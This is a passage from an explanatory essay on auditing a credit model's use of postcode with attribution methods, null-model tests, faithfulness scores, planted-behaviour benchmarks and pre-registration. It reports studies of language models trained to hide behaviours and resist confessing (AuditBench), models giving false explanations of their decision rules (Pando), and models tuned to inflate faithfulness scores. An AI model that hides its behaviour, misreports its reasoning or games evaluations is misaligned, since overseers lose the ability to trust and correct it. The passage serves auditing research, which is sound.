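*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to credit a feature that interacts with others. A feature's pure effect is what it adds when the model has no other features. Its full effect is what the output loses when only that feature is missing. The Shapley value lies between them and shares each interaction among the features involved.

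One of their examples contains the term 3 × X₁ × X₂, where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Let X₁ be debt relative to the average, and let X₂ be 1 for renters and −1 for homeowners. For a renter with a debt of 1, the pure effect of debt is 0, because its effects on renters and homeowners cancel. The Shapley value is 1.5 and the full effect is 3.

The three measures agree if the auditor explains renters and owners separately. Each gives debt an effect of 3 for this renter and −3 for an owner with the same debt. Splitting on a correlated feature can likewise bring marginal and conditional values closer together.

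GRANITE automates the search for such splits by growing a small decision tree. At each step it tries many splits of the data, keeps the one that leaves the least disagreement between two chosen explanations, and later prunes splits that helped too little. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on three kinds of model that predict hourly bicycle rentals. On held-out data, three levels of splits left 3–4% of the original disagreement between pure and full effects on single predictions, and 11–16% of the disagreement between marginal and conditional effects.

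The tree was built to make the explanations agree, so the agreement in these figures is not independent evidence that the explanations are correct. The method works best when effects change abruptly. A smooth interaction may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

Regional explanations can also mislead an auditor, because a feature that is constant within a region gets no marginal credit there: replacing it changes nothing. If the tree splits applicants by postcode, postcode can disappear from every regional explanation even though it determines each applicant's region, and so which pattern of risk applies to them. An auditor who uses GRANITE should therefore report the splits along with the attributions.

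### Methods as approximations of the model

Han and colleagues offer a more general account of why methods disagree. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple linear model g to the complex model f, using altered versions of the input. The weights of g are the attribution:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where x₀ is the input, ξ is a random alteration and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f. KernelSHAP matches the model's outputs with some features switched off, while SmoothGrad matches its slopes under random noise. They produce different weights because they fit the model in different places and by different standards.

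The researchers used this to derive a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least as big as the worst error of the best possible linear model. If the complex model is linear, that worst error is zero, so the theorem doesn't limit how well an explanation can fit.

The same problem affects tests used to decide which method is better. Han and colleagues tested methods on a neural network trained on life-expectancy data by altering the features each method ranked least important, which should barely change the predictions if the method is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradient did best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that rankings of methods in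 deletion and insertion tests also depend heavily on the value that replaces a deleted feature. An auditor who uses such a test to settle a disagreement has to justify how the test alters features, as well as how the method does.

The researchers recommend choosing a method that recovers the model exactly when the model is simple enough. This rule favours gradients for continuous inputs and selects (3, 2) in the opening example. It is sensible for an auditor who wants to reconstruct the formula. But an applicant who wants to know what pushed their score above the scores of approved applicants needs a comparison with those applicants, which the weights alone don't provide.

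### Diagnosing a disagreement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a short protocol for deciding whether a disagreement is real. With sampling and convergence as separate steps, an auditor can apply it in this order:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same feature units. One may explain the probability of default and the other its log-odds, or one may treat postcode as a single feature and the other as a column per district. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes image experiments in which the highlighted area moved when researchers covered larger or smaller squares.
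2. Check that both use the same value function. "SHAP" is not specific enough, because it could mean marginal or conditional values.
3. Give both the same baseline. In the opening example, postcode gets 6 against zero, 0 against the average applicant and −2 against someone whose postcode risk is 4, so even its sign depends on the comparison.
4. Match the sampling, including the perturbations and the reference data. The name of a method may not settle this either. Han and colleagues use "LIME" for a method that switches features on and off, while Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use it for one that adds Gaussian noise.
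5. Check that both calculations have converged. The error from sampling random feature orders shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. With Integrated Gradients, the attributions should add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. If they do not, the calculation needs more steps.
6. Treat whatever disagreement remains as a substantive conflict, and look for its cause in the model.

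If two methods still disagree after the first five steps, the cause is often an interaction between features. Herbinger and colleagues proved that when two explanations fill in missing features the same way and differ only in how they credit interactions, the gap between them is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. In the debt × postcode example, occlusion removes one feature at a time and gives each a full effect of 1, while the Shapley value gives each ½. The gap of ½ would be zero if debt and postcode acted separately. The auditor can report that the two features raise the score together, which neither attribution shows by itself.

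*Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes too far in claiming that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their defining choices. If a model ignores postcode, postcode's marginal Shapley value is zero against every baseline. A converged value of 6 against one baseline therefore proves that the model uses postcode, and the lender cannot rebut this by pointing to a value of 0 against another baseline.

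The size of a disagreement can also reveal differences between models. In Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray study, changing the method lowered InceptionV3's measured stability by 17.3% but DenseNet201's by only 1.3%, which reversed the ranking of the networks. Both networks were tested with the same two methods, so the difference must come from the networks, though the researchers only hypothesize about which part of the networks' design is responsible.

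### What an attribution cannot settle

Even two methods that agree perfectly may not answer the auditor's question. Bilodeau and colleagues studied whether someone who sees only an attribution can infer how the model would respond if one feature changed by a moderate amount. They proved that this can be impossible under four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline.
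- The method is linear. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

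SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. For methods with these two properties, any test based only on the attribution has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin flip.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the applicant but receive the same attribution. In the opening example, 3 × debt + 2 × postcode risk and 3 × debt alone are such a pair, because both give (3, 0) against the average applicant although only the first responds to postcode. With linear models, the auditor could expose the difference by changing the baseline. But richer models can produce any chosen attribution through how they behave far from the applicant.

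The construction in this theorem gives a feature the same attribution under every complete and linear method with the same baseline, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is wrong to present the theorem as a proof that methods must disagree. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could give postcode exactly the same attribution without showing whether a different postcode would have changed the decision.

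To test the methods on the kinds of models people train, rather than on a worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Both tests concerned changes within 10% of a feature's range, which favours local methods, so the experiment does not show that SHAP is useless for comparing an applicant with a distant reference.

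In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. These explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple in a suitable sense, for example that it is a shallow tree. An auditor therefore benefits from asking the lender for verifiable limits on the model's complexity as well as for explanations.

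Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the end task precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries can detect whether a model is sensitive to a 5% change in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate over 90%, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, but an audit of one feature needs few. If the lender recognises 200 postcodes, the auditor can submit the refused application with each of the other 199 and count the approvals.

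Different versions of the postcode question call for different calculations:

| Question | Suitable calculation |
|---|---|
| Would this applicant have got the loan with another postcode? | Rerun the application with every postcode |
| Does the model use postcode for anyone? | Change the postcode on many applications and look for any change in score |
| What separates this applicant's score from those of approved applicants? | Marginal Shapley values with approved applicants as the reference |
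| Does the score vary with postcode even if the lender left postcode out? | Correlation between score and postcode, or conditional Shapley values |

### Whether disagreement is harmless

Disagreement may not be a problem when the methods measure different things and each measures its own correctly. In the opening example, all three rows were correct. An auditor who had already decided to compare the applicant with the average would have no reason to worry if comparing with zero gave a different result.

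The defence fails if the lender chooses the question after seeing the answers. Suppose it calculates all three rows and reports only that postcode contributed nothing compared with an average applicant. The statement is true, but most readers will wrongly conclude that postcode played no part in the refusal. With enough baselines to choose from, a lender can usually find a true statement that leaves the same false impression.

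The lender may not even need to search for a reference group that hides the effect of postcode. Suppose it compares each refused applicant with approved applicants from the same postcode, which sounds fair and perhaps more careful than using a national average. Because the applicant and the reference group share a postcode, the marginal Shapley value of postcode is zero for every applicant and every model, including one that refuses people almost entirely because of where they live. Before accepting a comparison, an auditor should ask whether it could have revealed an effect of postcode if there were one.

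Elangovan and Ting argue that one well-chosen method is not enough, because researchers have no agreed criteria for matching methods to models, and a result from one method supports a claim only about what that method measures. Their argument is weaker when the question is as specific as those in the table, because the question then largely determines the calculation. It applies fully to vague questions such as "which features mattered?", which let researchers choose the baseline and the value function after seeing what each would show.

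The auditor has to choose the output, the comparison group and the treatment of correlated features before calculating any attributions, so that the results can't influence those choices. An auditor with several questions can specify them all in advance and answer each separately. If the results suggest a new question, the auditor can pursue it, but should test the answer on applicants whose explanations nobody has yet examined.

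## Testing the tools before relying on them

Once the question is settled, the auditor has to choose which tools to use before seeing how any of them explains the lender's refusal. To do this, the auditor tests every candidate on other models, ideally ones where the right answer is already known. A sound tool should find nothing in a null model, which lacks the mechanism in question, and should find the mechanism in a model where researchers have planted it. Faithfulness scores, which rate an explanation by changing the input and measuring the output, don't need a known answer, but they have other problems.

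### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content. It tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations in each layer, and checked whether the main directions of variation correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the network had never learned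 anything about language.

A correction for multiple comparisons would probably leave none of the correlations statistically significant. An auditor who runs 600 tests at the 0.05 level should expect about 30 to reach significance by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.00008.

The correction would not remove a probe's success on a network with random layers, because that success may not be due to chance. A review containing "awful" gives the network a different input from one containing "wonderful", and random layers scramble that difference without erasing it. The activations therefore carry information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that training put it there.

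### Comparing a result with random networks

To avoid that mistake, the auditor can compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that works for any tool with a numerical measure of success:

1. Choose the measure, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Build B null networks with the same architecture but random weights.
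3. Run the identical pipeline on each one, including training a new probe.
4. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).
5. Report how far the real network exceeds the null networks, as well as the p-value.

Suppose a probe recovers an applicant's district from the lender's network with 78% accuracy, and three of 20 random networks do at least as well. Then p = 4/21 = 0.19, which is little evidence that training made the network represent districts. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

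Comparing a trained model with randomised copies can overturn a conclusion. Sentiment probes on trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the input words.

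The choice of null network determines what the test can show. To test a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each input word) and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in location on their own, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The later layers therefore added something, but a comparison with guessing would also have credited them with the embeddings' contribution.

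Shuffling the labels gives a null test that takes less compute, but it can be far too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physical equations, found that every concept it tested passed a shuffling test. The concepts vary smoothly in space, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. *PhysSAE* instead compared each network with untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of the results from those networks.

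The lender's data would cause a similar problem. Shuffling postcodes among applicants breaks the link between postcode and income, so a postcode probe would score higher on the real postcodes than on the shuffled ones even if the network encoded only income. Comparing the real network with a random one avoids this problem because both receive the same correlated inputs.

### Older checks on attributions and probes

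In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for attribution methods. One replaces the model's weights with random values, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases the attributions should change. An attribution map that only traces the outline of a dog in a photograph will look the same whatever the network computes. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods for explaining image networks, failed the random-weights check.

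Newer methods can fail the randomisation test too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00. The paper also acknowledges that randomising a network from the top down has important shortcomings as a test, and treats the result as one diagnostic among several.

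*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the 2018 checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that seeded a random number generator with the model's weights and returned the numbers as attributions would pass both.

Probes need a further check because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. In a control task, the researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise more than any property of the network.

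A standard quality score for sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as features, may not distinguish a trained model from a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which words in a text had been correctly marked as activating it. Scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence.

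Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a feature's activation across words, which is higher when the activation is more spread out. Entropy alone would be a poor test because it was also high when noise replaced the embeddings. An auditor who wants to use these features should report both measures and compare them with those from a random model.

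### Faithfulness scores

Most faithfulness scores measure how the output changes when part of the input is deleted. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measure the drop in the model's probability for its original decision. Sufficiency is the drop when only the features named in the explanation are kept. It should be low, because those features should be enough to support the decision. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, and it should be high because the decision should depend on them.

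Suppose the lender's model starts with a refusal probability of 0.1. It adds 0.5 if income, postcode or both are unfavourable, and 0.3 if debt is unfavourable. An applicant with all three problems has a refusal probability of 0.9. The auditor deletes a feature by giving it a favourable value.

| Features named in the explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
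|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Postcode | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Debt | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Income and postcode | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

Sufficiency ranks postcode above debt and comprehensiveness ranks them the other way round, but both scores are correct. Postcode's comprehensiveness score of zero means that a better postcode alone would not have lowered this applicant's refusal probability. It does not mean that the model ignores postcode, because a bad postcode adds 0.5 to the refusal probability of anyone with a good income.

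*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third score, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the input changes. The paper also reconstructs eight scores and traces their differences to three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. It argues that faithfulness does not determine these choices, so the auditor has to justify them by the explanation's purpose.

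One of its results gives auditors reason to be suspicious of good scores. For a fixed number of reasons, the Wells Fargo procedure for refusal letters always selects the set that maximises a particular faithfulness score, a correlation weighted in the same way as the Shapley value. A lender using this procedure could truthfully report, for every letter it sent, that no other set of reasons scored higher.

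Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared faithfulness scores on tabular classification and found that the scores disagreed about which explanations were faithful. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reports that faithfulness scores for circuits are very sensitive to the experimental setup.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two pass-or-fail tests of whether verbal explanations are faithful, using a set of common-sense questions. Averaged over four language models, the tests gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations. One test passed about 19 percentage points more explanations than the other, so a provider that chose its test after seeing the results could make its explanations look considerably more faithful.

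Providers can also change the model to raise the score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues dramatically inflated the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of text classifiers without changing their predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, 2023). This works because deletion produces inputs that would never occur in normal use, so the model's behaviour on them can change without affecting its ordinary predictions. The lender could train its model to lower the refusal probability whenever the features usually named in its explanations are blank. This would raise comprehensiveness without changing the decision for any real applicant.

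The auditor therefore has to commit to a score, and to how it deletes features, by the time they choose the explanation method. It also helps to check how often the score ranks a correct explanation of a simple model above a random explanation.

### Models with planted behaviours

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents describing it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

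An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
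| Sampling the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (dictating the start of the model's reply), with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. They helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts, so the gain depended as much on how the agent used the tools as on the tools themselves.

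White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped with some models and not others. When the researchers planted the behaviour with documents and then used the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% without a tool to 46.9% with one. When they planted it with example conversations and used the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

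A tool can make an audit less successful even when its output contains useful evidence. The agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs by chatting alone, but in only 37 when it also had the Petri transcripts. Agents with the transcripts asked the model fewer questions and spent many of them on hypotheses drawn from the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as agents improve. An auditor should therefore test the analyst and the tool together.

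Two features of the benchmark limit what an auditor can infer from these rates. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rate does not penalise false alarms. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the models, and tools tend to do better on cases their developers have already worked on. Sparse autoencoders had their clearest success on one of these 12, where they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one of 16 runs to eight.

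In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test much closer to the loan audit. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation naming other fields, and a third had no training in explanation.

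The analyst, again a language model, saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict the rest. The table shows its percentage accuracy, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 percentage points.

| What the analyst had besides ten decisions | Models not trained to explain | Honest explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
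| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were honest. RelP beat asking by 3.3 points when the models had no training in explanation, and by 5.6 points when they gave false explanations. Since an auditor seldom knows which case applies, a tool that works about equally well in all three cases is valuable.

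For the postcode question, it matters more whether the analyst named the right fields. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrongly named ones. Without trained explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4. Its attributions depended mostly on whether a field was part of the rule. The logit lens, however, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, gave scores that depended mainly on which field was being scored. A tool like the logit lens might give postcode a high score in any model, including a null model that ignored postcode.

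These gains depend on data being scarce. RelP's lead over using the decisions alone was about ten points when the analyst had only three decisions, and it shrank as the analyst got more. An auditor who can query the lender's model freely would learn more by changing the postcode directly.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant behaviours by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow task, which may leave traces that natural behaviours don't. A tool could then succeed by detecting those traces rather than the behaviour itself. But Wang, Bau and Wallace found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) that fine-tuning can also damage a model. This damage may make tools look worse than they are.

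Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again in 80 of the Pando models, using a different training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining repaired much of this. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule.

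Zhong and colleagues argued that failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for real audits. The retraining result weakens that argument for the logit lens, which may have failed partly because the original models were damaged.

However, a model that stays closer to the original is not always easier to audit. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical models, about patients' gender, age and race. They measured what share of the words surfaced by the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, was relevant to the bias. For race, the share was higher in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but for gender, it was lower in models that had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40). These correlations do not establish that preserving a model's abilities changes what a tool finds, but they are a reason not to rely on planted models from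 a single training method.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that no one had planted. An AI investigator looked for them in a model's answers, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

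A second AI agent then saw the original exchange and had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. The agent could use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions, even when the researchers replaced the agent with models from two other companies.

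Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so the auditor needs to know which part of the prompt produced the behaviour. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

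This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours carries over, at least for tools that read activations. It is less relevant to gradient methods, which did best in Pando but which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. They also excluded tools that intervene on the model, since these could come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. They kept only behaviours with a clean, testable cause, so the result may not apply when causes are harder to isolate.

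### A pilot for the loan audit

The lender's auditor can make planted models that are more natural than most. A credit model is usually small enough to train from scratch, so the auditor can ask for the lender's training procedure and use it on altered data. The auditor could train 20 copies on records in which past decisions depended on postcode, and 20 on records with postcodes reassigned at random. The first 20 would then learn to depend on postcode through ordinary training rather than a later patch.

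Before testing any tool, the auditor should run many applications through each copy, changing only the postcode, to confirm which copies' outputs change. A copy trained on random postcodes may still have learned to depend on them slightly by accident. Someone other than the analyst should keep the list of copies that use postcode, so that the analyst doesn't know which they are.

If a method flags postcode in 16 of the 20 copies that use it and in two of the 20 that don't, its estimated miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. These estimates are rough because there are so few copies, and the 95% confidence interval for the 80% detection rate is about 58% to 92%. The planted dependence should also vary in strength, because a method that finds a large postcode effect may miss a small one.

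The auditor needs to set the pass mark before the pilot, and to be careful about testing many tools, because useless ones can pass by chance. If each of 13 useless tools has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. Retesting the successful tools on fresh copies would expose most of these lucky results.

The pilot can also show which tools make the same mistakes. If two tools miss the same four copies, they should count as little more than one tool.

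## Writing the analysis plan before seeing the results

After the pilot, the auditor knows which tools work, but could still run all of them on the lender's model and keep the most convenient answer. Pre-registration prevents this. The auditor writes down the question, the methods and the decision rule before producing any explanation of the lender's model, and gives the dated document to someone who will not let anyone change it.

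### Origins in medicine and psychology

Clinical-trial registries began in the 1960s to help doctors recruit patients. According to Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, researchers only later saw them as a remedy for publication bias, the tendency of studies that find no effect to stay unpublished. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022).

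*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Trial registration may explain much of the drop, but other things also changed over those decades, including the standard of care that a new drug had to beat.

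Psychologists took up the idea after 2011, when Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Critics blamed flexible analysis. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, recall that this worried other psychologists because many of them worked in the same way. The Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans and data, hosted some of the first registered psychology studies in 2012. A year later the journal *Cortex* began accepting registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers run the experiment.

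### Evidence that it works

If registration restrains researchers, registered studies should support their own hypotheses less often. The first four rows below come from psychology.

| Registered studies | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports and registry entries, first hypothesis | 64% | 79% |
| Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports and registry entries, all formal analyses | 48% | 66% |
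| Registry entries only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Sports science papers from 2024 | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Parapsychology, with a reviewed registry | 16% | 46.6% |

The gap is widest where someone other than the researcher reviews the plan. It disappears in the fourth row. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), the source for that row, compared 193 psychology studies that had only a registry entry with 193 matched unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples and more often justified their sample size with a power calculation, but they reported just as many positive results.

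The plan's level of detail also matters. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, but trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking and publication bias.

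The parapsychology comparison is the most useful recent one for an auditor, because an audit registry could work the same way. The parapsychology registry's administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and ask for revisions to almost all. They then post each plan publicly, and the researchers cannot change or withdraw it once testing starts. Wiseman and Watt found that 16 of 100 registered hypotheses succeeded, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered papers from the same journals.

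Some of that gap probably has other causes. Nobody assigned studies to the registry at random, so more careful researchers may have chosen it. The registry also includes results that were never published in a journal, while the comparison group contains only published papers, so publication bias may explain part of the gap.

Researchers often don't follow the plans they register. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) checked 134 registered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them, the registration contained no hypothesis or a different one. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) compared 300 registrations with the resulting papers and found inconsistencies in the variables, the data collection, the statistical model and the criteria for drawing conclusions. A registered plan therefore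 protects readers only if it is detailed and someone compares it with the report.

### What the plan has to fix

Maziarz quotes a demanding ideal from Wicherts and colleagues, that a plan should describe every step, allow only one reading of each, and rule out any other steps. A plan for an interpretability audit would therefore specify at least the following.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The claim, in testable form | "The model relies on postcode" can survive any result. A claim with a number in it can fail. |
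| Model version | The lender could otherwise retrain until the explanation looked better. |
| How the auditor samples inputs | Hand-picked applications can make almost any explanation look right. |
| Methods and settings | Any setting left open is a choice the auditor can make after seeing the results. |
| Primary method | When methods disagree, someone has to have decided already which one answers the question. |
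| Metric | One pair of explanations can score 1 on feature agreement and 1/3 on rank agreement. |
| Null model | A postcode effect means little if models trained on random postcodes show one as large. |
| Rule for combining or choosing | "Any method flags postcode" and "every method flags postcode" can give opposite verdicts. |
| Tie-break | If postcode ties for third place, the auditor could count it in the top three or leave it out. |
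| Result that counts against the claim | Without one, the auditor can explain away every unwelcome finding. |
| How the auditor logs deviations | Readers need to know what changed, and whether anyone had seen results first. |

Analysis plans can easily omit the model version. Sharma and colleagues had software search for a model that was at least as accurate as a baseline, but in which the baseline's most important feature was no longer among the top three. On a credit-approval dataset, the search took 2 minutes and 17 seconds. They suggest that registered plans could help if the plans cover the whole range of models and settings that such software can try. An auditor examining one model already in use can name that model in the plan.

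A loosely worded clause can undermine an otherwise careful analysis plan. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 12 published claims under a plan that set a margin of 2 percentage points and added in brackets that a claim's own margin also applied if it stated one. The researchers took this as permission to use claim-specific margins, which raised the number of claims below a planning threshold from one to five. After a further ruling, they published a count of four, which stood for ten days until they realised that no source had stated a margin, so the clause never applied. Readers can trace these changes because the researchers added dated amendments to the plan and left its original text unchanged.

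Changing a plan is sometimes right, provided the reader can see how the change affects the results. The survey protocol *From Assistance to Autonomy* commits its researchers to a table that gives, for each deviation, the original decision, the change, the reason and the result of the original analysis. When Bennett and colleagues found too few papers from the lowest-ranked group of journals, they merged it with the next group, explained why, and published the originally planned analysis in a supplement.

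### Separating the pilot from the audit

During the pilot, the auditor can look at and change anything. The pilot uses old applications and the retrained copies of the model whose use of postcode is already known. None of this material counts towards the audit's result, so the auditor can safely use it to choose thresholds.

A full rehearsal on the pilot copies also exposes choices nobody had noticed. Maziarz cites a study of medical researchers in the Netherlands who made some decisions during a registered trial without considering any alternative, so they could not have known to register them as choices. In the loan audit, a rehearsal might reveal that some applications have no postcode, or that the lender calculates an area's average house price from the postcode and gives the model both.

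The audit itself needs applications nobody has yet explained. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) sealed its test data and opened them only after freezing the plan. The loan auditor can go further by using refusals the lender has not yet issued.

### A plan for the loan audit

Suppose the lender's model recognises 200 postcodes, and the auditor can run it freely. All the thresholds in this plan are invented.

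| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Postcode decides more than 5% of the model's refusals. It decides a refusal if the model would approve the same application with at least 20 of the other 199 postcodes. |
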